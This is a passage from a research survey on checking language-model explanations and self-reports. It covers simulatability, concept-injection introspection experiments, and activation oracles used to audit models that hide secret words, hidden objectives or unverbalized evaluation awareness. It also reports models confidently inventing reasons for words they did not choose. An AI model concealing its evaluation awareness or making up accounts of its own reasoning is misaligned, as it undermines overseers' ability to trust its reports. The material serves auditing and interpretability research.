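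The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Lee revealed the truth after correct answers too, so an accurate model had fewer errors to diagnose and less reason to mention stereotypes. Each session also started fresh, so a good diagnosis in one could not have improved the answers in another. DeepSeek's diagnosis may well be right, since a model that treats formal writing as a sign of age is relying on a stereotype.

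It would help to run a forced-answer version of the study in which the tester sometimes tells the model that a correct match was wrong. If the model's replies blamed stereotyping as readily as they do after real mistakes, they would not be evidence of what caused its answers. This version would also need many more texts, since the study used only three.

### Whether an explanation predicts other answers

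Simulatability, the extent to which an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do, is a more practical standard. Researchers measure it by comparing an observer's predictions with and without the explanation.

A rationale can pass this test just by giving the answer away. If the observer has to predict whether a model called a review positive, "the reviewer clearly loved the film" settles the matter without revealing anything about how the model works. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*:

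1. Have the observer predict the model's answer from the input alone.
2. Have the observer predict it from the input and the explanation.
3. Have the observer predict it from the explanation alone. If this prediction is right, count the explanation as leaking.
4. Compute the gain from step 1 to step 2 separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two gains with equal weight.

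Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer. The observer's accuracy rises from 60% to 100% on those 80 and falls from 60% to 55% on the other 20. The raw gain over all 100 cases is 31 points, but the adjusted score is the average of the two groups' changes, (40 − 5) / 2 = 17.5. Leaking explanations still count, because an explanation can reveal the answer and be a good one, but they no longer get more weight for being more numerous.

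Another approach is to have the observer predict the answer to a different question. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked three small language models pairs of questions about the same passage. GPT-5-mini saw the passage, the first question and the model's answer to it, and had to predict the model's answer to the second question. It saw the first answer with or without an explanation, so an explanation could not help by revealing that answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that were exactly right.

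| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Reason given after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The last two rows come from a separate method, not from the model's own account. This method found the influential text by altering the passage and observing the effect on the answer. A quoted sentence chosen this way was much more useful than the model's explanation after the fact.

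Reasoning written in advance was the most useful, but it can leak the second answer. In one example, a model's reasoning noted that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine. The second question was when that office was founded, so GPT-5-mini could predict that the model would probably decline to answer.

Hong and Roth also used each model's reasoning to predict the other models' answers, which works as an unrelated-target baseline. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model. The gap of about 6 points is modest evidence that the reasoning also carries information about Llama itself.

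### Evidence that self-reports carry information

The evidence is stronger when a model correctly reports facts about itself that nobody could guess from the task. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. An explanation that was only plausible would not have matched random weights. The *Pando* experiments described earlier also support this, because stated reasons were the most useful information when models had learned to give true ones.

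Other evidence is disputed. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. Song and colleagues argue that this is because models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself.

A question about an inner state can also have no true answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model sees ten numbered options and must secretly choose one. Every run had the same text up to this point, and therefore the same internal state. If that state had contained a choice, the model should have named the same option in every run when questioned later. Instead, the models' answers were spread over all ten options. A user who asked only once would have received a definite answer and had no way to tell from it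 that the model hadn't made a choice.

In the positive control, the text stated that the secret choice was number 8, and the model assigned about 99.9% of its answer probability to option 8. When asked for the value at that position instead of its number, both models tested were right in all 160 cases. These results show that models can report a secret choice stated in the text, but not that they can read one from their activations.

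### Reporting a concept that a researcher has injected

Lindsey tested that ability by creating the inner state himself. The experiments used Anthropic's Claude models and a method called concept injection, which adds a steering vector for a known concept while the model answers a question about its own state:

1. Choose a word, such as "bread", and make a vector from the model's activations on "Tell me about bread", minus its average activations for other words.
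2. Explain to the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into it.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. Add the vector in some trials and leave the model unaltered in others.

A report counts as correct only if it mentions the injected concept and the model reports the injection before its output has revealed that concept. Otherwise the model could infer the concept from its own text, for example from having written repeatedly about bread.

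Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The publicly available models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection, so the true rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. Under these conditions, a "yes" is more than six times as likely with an injection as without one. Versions trained to avoid refusals sometimes had a high false-positive rate, and models with no training beyond text prediction did no better with an injection than without one.

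The wording of the question also affects the false-positive rate. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, it answered yes in 20% of trials with no injection and 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of 50 replies in trials with an injection suggested awareness of the injection.

Random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors before the model reported anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. Lindsey also considered whether the vector might simply make the model more likely to talk about bread, with "yes" as the easiest way to bring it up. In another version of the prompt, the model could name any concept if it detected nothing. The success rate hardly changed, at 18% of 50 trials.

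### Unrelated questions under the same injection

An injection might make the model say "yes" to any question, and trials without an injection cannot rule this out. To test for it, researchers keep the injection and ask about something else. Lindsey asked unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used more demanding controls on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent trials, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither gave a false positive in trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). The models again showed little bias towards "yes" on direct factual questions.

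The results changed when the control questions resembled the real one. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that they had. Lederman and Mahowald treat this as a bias towards "yes" specific to this kind of prompt, and base their main conclusions on layers where it was weak. Even at one of those layers, in 29% of trials an injection led Qwen to report feeling that it had hands. In 16.3% of trials, it said yes when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

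The models reported an injected thought more often than any of these absurdities at the selected layers, so some of the effect seems to be real. But the fair baseline is well above the 0% rate found without an injection. At the layer where Qwen claimed to have hands, it reported an injected thought in 53.9% of trials on average, less than twice as often as it made that claim.

The models were also poor at naming the concept. Qwen named it correctly in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer, and 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, Qwen named the concept far less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can sometimes detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On this view, the models name the concept correctly because the injection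 itself pushes them to mention it.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more evidence in *Latent Introspection* that models can identify an injected concept. They injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while the model processed an earlier turn of the conversation, and removed it before asking about the injection. By default, the probability of a "yes" answer was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. After the model read a document explaining how it might have access to its earlier states, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%.

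Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked four kinds of control question under the same injection:

- Factual questions with an obvious "yes" or "no" answer shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points.
- Matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, shifted by up to 8.0 points.
- Factual questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points.

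The first item covers two of the four kinds. The question about injection shifted by at most 39.1 points, but under several prompts the confusing questions shifted more. An injection evidently has more effect when the model is uncertain, and the model is probably uncertain about questions on its inner states. Easy questions are therefore a weak control, much as random directions are for steering vectors.

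Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the best of 24 prompts, it nearly always identified "programming" and usually identified "death" and "truth", but it never identified "cats" or "bread". A general bias towards answering "yes" cannot explain these results. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may only make the model more likely to output the concept's name, without the model recognizing anything. The prompts did not work reliably on other models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

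A control can also give a misleading pass. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compares the question about injection with "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" at twelve combinations of layer and strength. The model's average preference between "yes" and "no" on the sum was close to zero, and the paper takes this to rule out a general bias. But an average near zero can hide shifts in opposite directions. The preferences on the two questions had a correlation of 0.999 across the twelve settings, and settings that pushed the model towards "yes" on one question also pushed it towards "yes" on the other, as a general bias would.

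### Disowning a word that the model did not choose

Lindsey also ran a version of the forced-answer test that asked Claude models about their own intentions. A model read a sentence and was asked to name the word that came to mind. Lindsey filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

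The models could have disowned the word "bread" just by noticing that it did not fit the sentence. So Lindsey left the text unchanged but added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations from before the filled-in reply. Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often and sometimes claimed to have meant it. Vectors for random other words served as a baseline. Adding the "bread" vector only later, while the model read the question about its intention, did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activations from before the word appeared, and not just on how well the word fitted the text.

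The effect was strongest just over halfway through Opus 4.1's layers. The layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, about two thirds of the way through, was ineffective here, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

Even so, "I meant to say it" was false in every case, because Lindsey had chosen the word. When Opus 4.1 accepted the word, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, and in one case it then backed away from that reason because it was so strange. A single reply thus combined a claim that depended on the model's inner state with an invented explanation.

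## Whether a method should be able to decline, and how that has been built

People rely on measuring instruments even though they return an answer every time. This counts against an old argument from the philosophy of science that a method with an answer for everything gives its users no information.

### Theories that explain everything

In *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, the philosopher of science Popper (1962) recalled friends who admired Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler because their theories seemed able to explain practically everything in their fields. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. A Freudian could attribute the crime to repression and the rescue to sublimation. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior and had to prove their daring, one by killing and the other by attempting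 a rescue.

Admirers took this constant fit as the best evidence for the theories. Popper came to see it as their weakness, because he could think of no behaviour that either theory would fail to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how he contrasted them with Einstein's theory, which had testable implications. Einstein's theory predicted how far the Sun would bend passing starlight, and observations during an eclipse could have shown that prediction was wrong.

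Applied to explanation methods, the argument has two premises:

1. A report is evidence for a claim only if the report is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.
2. The method gives the same report whether or not the claim is true.

It follows that the report is no evidence for the claim. The first premise restates the point that a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves every belief unchanged. The second premise is true of fewer methods than it might seem, because a method that always returns an answer need not always return the same one. Suppose a method has to name a hidden word, and it names "moon" for a model that hides "moon" and "leaf" for a model that hides "leaf". Naming a word is no evidence that a model hides one, but if a model does hide a word, the method's answer is good evidence of which word it is.

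Popper's complaint also applies to single answers. "The secret word is 'moon'" could turn out to be false, whereas "the model is working through the problem" fits almost anything. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles' answers are often too vague to falsify, and that the oracles confidently invent details when a user pushes for specifics.

### Rulers always return a number too

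A ruler gives a length for any object, and a regression gives a slope for almost any set of points. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that explanation methods are tools of this kind. A statistic such as the mean condenses a dataset into a few numbers. An explanation condenses a model:

F(f, D, x) = a short list of numbers,

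where f is the model, D is the distribution of its inputs and x is the input in question. The gradient, SHAP and Grad-CAM all fit this description, and so does a model's error rate. F has a value for every model, whether or not the value is useful to anyone.

A useful statistic needs what Bordt and colleagues call an interpretation, which is a clear relationship to a question people have. Counterfactual explanations have one because they give the smallest change to an input that would change the model's prediction, though the answer holds only for that input. According to Bordt and colleagues, methods that score the importance of features lack an interpretation, because different methods give very different scores for the same prediction and so cannot all be measuring the same thing. They doubt that benchmarks can supply one, since nobody would choose between the mean and the median by testing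 which scores higher on a collection of distributions.

A ruler is informative because its reading varies with the length of the object and its error is known. On this view, an explanation method need not be able to decline. It is defective if its output barely varies with the facts, as when the activation oracle gave "the number 10" for very different sums, or if nobody has measured how far wrong it can be.

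An error estimate can serve the same purpose as a refusal. If a regression gives a slope of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.5, the reader can't tell from the data whether the slope is even positive. For explanations that are not numbers, such as circuits or algorithms, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting a confidence set, meaning all the explanations that the evidence does not rule out. If that set contained hundreds of incompatible circuits, the reader would know that the evidence had not singled one out.

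Some methods produce a result small enough to suggest that the explanation is weak, but then rescale it, which hides how small it was. This happened with the heat maps of integrated gradients and with steering vectors built from shuffled pairs. Reporting the size before rescaling would take no extra work.

The comparison with rulers does not hold for some questions. Every object has a length and every class score has a gradient, but not every model has a secret word, so asking which word a model is hiding assumes there is one. The claim that a network saw a flute in a photograph can also be entirely false, and supporting it requires a cut-off from null models or another source. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that descriptive statistics suit questions about what a model does on ordinary inputs. Many researchers make stronger claims, such as that one component carries out a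 particular step, and they need interventions to test them.

### The exemption for exploratory work

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its demands because such work is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar exception. In their checklist for explainability papers, they ask whether any experiment could refute the paper's main claim. But they mainly criticize methods meant to help users, not research on model internals whose goal is scientific understanding.

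The exemption is reasonable for a researcher who will test every suggestion anyway. A false lead then wastes only time, while a tool that declined too readily might withhold a surprising and valuable idea.

However, some people who use explanation methods don't test the explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method. Of these, 23.5% had either not evaluated whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed they were, and 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem. The sample is small, and people who liked the tools may have been more willing to take part.

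An exploratory tool also has to suggest better ideas than researchers could get with less effort. Natural language autoencoders have not clearly done this, because in four of their published successes, older language models could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour.

### How the wording of a question hides an absence

A forced choice between two answers does not allow "neither". Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign "§" in its reply whenever it recognized that it was being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then asked an activation oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, and compared the oracle's logits for the two words. This comparison would have produced a score even if the model had formed no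 view.

Donnelly and colleagues tried 18 versions of this measurement, including both orders of the two options because an oracle may be biased towards one position. The best version predicted the sign with a median AUROC of 0.632 across four sets of prompts, where guessing gives 0.5. With the oracle's special training switched off, the same version scored 0.362. But the untrained model's own best version scored 0.580, so the training had added little. A user who saw one forced answer could not have known how weak the signal was.

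Yes-no questions allow a negative answer, but a "no" may be only a default. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, one oracle's answers were 50% accurate, no better than chance, but the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. The logits contained considerable information about sycophancy that was missing from the oracle's answers because it defaulted to "No".

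Leading questions cause a different problem. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, gave oracles the secret-word test with 20 possible words, asking questions such as "What is the secret word in this text?" Many of the wrong answers were words like "secret", which the oracle had taken from the question.

They also tried giving the oracle a list. For each of the 20 words, they measured s_i, the log of the probability that the oracle would give that word as its answer. They then computed

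confidence in word i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

The confidences add up to 1, so some word always comes out on top. Adding the same amount to every s_i leaves the confidences unchanged, so the formula discards the overall level of the scores, which would show that none of the words fits. With three candidates at −2, −4 and −4, the best one gets a confidence of 79%. It also gets 79% when the scores are −12, −14 and −14, although every candidate is then about 22,000 times less likely as an answer.

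In this study the right word was always on the list, so the problem could not appear. Leaving the right word off would be an easy negative control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers who restrict a method to a short list of candidates report the restriction, so that readers can treat it as an assumption rather than a finding.

### Five measures of an oracle's confidence

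Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of attaching a confidence to an oracle's answer:

- Candidate scoring uses the list and the formula above.
- Agreement is the share of 20 sampled answers that give the most common word.
- Answer probability is the probability the oracle assigned to the word it wrote.
- Label probability comes from asking the oracle how confident it is and measuring how likely it is to reply "very high", out of five fixed labels.
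- Stated confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked.

They tested each measure on 6,000 answers from each of four oracles. To get the calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the range across the four oracles, with agreement measured at the standard sampling temperature of 1.

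| Measure | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate scoring | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Label probability | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Stated confidence | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

Candidate scoring was best at separating right answers from wrong ones on every oracle. At least 90% of the more confident half of its answers were right.

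Candidate scoring also found words that the oracles failed to write. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, and scoring picked the right word in 32% to 48% of these cases, compared with 5% by chance. Torrielli and colleagues think that generic words like "secret" take probability away from the right answer in free text. An empty or generic answer is poor evidence that the activations held nothing, even though the 14% of answers that one oracle left blank might look like honest refusals.

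For free text, agreement was the most dependable measure, although others beat it on particular oracles. Its worst calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.26 for answer probability and 0.43 for label probability. The sampling temperature affects how often the answers agree, and five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature.

The oracles' stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In one example, an oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer about a model that was hiding "blue", while agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Another oracle output "100" almost every time.

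A low calibration error can be misleading by itself, because giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the overall accuracy, also produces one. Torrielli and colleagues rescaled one oracle's stated confidence scores using half of the answers, and the error on the other half fell from 0.58 to about 0.01. The rescaled scores could still not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. When they fitted the rescaling on ten secret words and tested it on the other ten, the error was still about 0.22.

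Every model in the study had a secret, so the results show whether confidence is lower when the oracle names the wrong word, but not whether it would be low for a model without a secret. An auditor of an ordinary model would need to know that too.

### Training an oracle to be less vague

Bauer and colleagues tried to improve the answers themselves. They suspected that the standard training data taught oracles to guess, because many of its questions asked for details that are hard to recover from activations. To make replacement data, they had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the later part. The question must be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part, but plausibly answerable from its activations.

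They also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, trained it on text the subject model had written, and doubled the strength at which the activations enter the oracle. Together, these changes raised the average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where guessing scores zero. The score for giving specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205.

At first, invented details became more common. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to the new training data, which led the oracle to make more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. The score for avoiding invention later rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. This score is only a rough measure of how much an oracle makes up, because it averages four tests, one of which is naming the numbers in a sum. The language models that judged some of the answers were also unreliable.

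The improved oracles still frequently give made-up answers, but less often when they receive activations from more words. None of the four changes trained them to answer that they could not tell.

### What declining costs

Users can make an oracle decline by sampling several answers to the same question and discarding the result if they disagree. Bauer and colleagues tried this on a secret-word test, where 46.6% of unfiltered answers were right. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept the result only if at least eight agreed. This left answers to 19.4% of the questions, and 94.3% of those answers were right.

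For every 1,000 questions, the filter leaves about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, compared with 466 right and 534 wrong without it. It removes nearly all the wrong answers, but also about 60% of the right ones.

The same trade-off appears when the target may be absent. Suppose a method scores 10,000 questions, and the target is present in 1,000 of them. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when the target is absent and on 2 when it is present. This gives an AUROC of 0.92, as good as candidate scoring on its weakest oracle. The method reports the target only if the score is above a threshold.

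| Threshold | Targets found | Targets missed | False reports | Share of reports that are right | Chance the target is present if there is no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 10% | – |
| 1 | 841 | 159 | 1,428 | 37% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 205 | 71% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 159 | 841 | 12 | 93% | 8.6% |

Raising the threshold makes reports more trustworthy but makes the absence of a report less trustworthy. At a threshold of 3, the absence of a report lowers the chance that the target is present only from 10% to 8.6%, so an auditor could not conclude from it that the target is absent. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a method whose scores better separate cases where the target is present from cases where it is absent.

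The right threshold depends on what each error costs. If p is the probability that the target is present, M is the cost of missing it and C is the cost of a false report, then reporting it is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + M).

If missing a hidden objective is 99 times as bad as investigating a false lead, an auditor should investigate any suspected objective with a probability above 1%. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A method that reports a well-calibrated probability lets each auditor apply their own threshold, whereas a built-in refusal imposes the same one on everyone.
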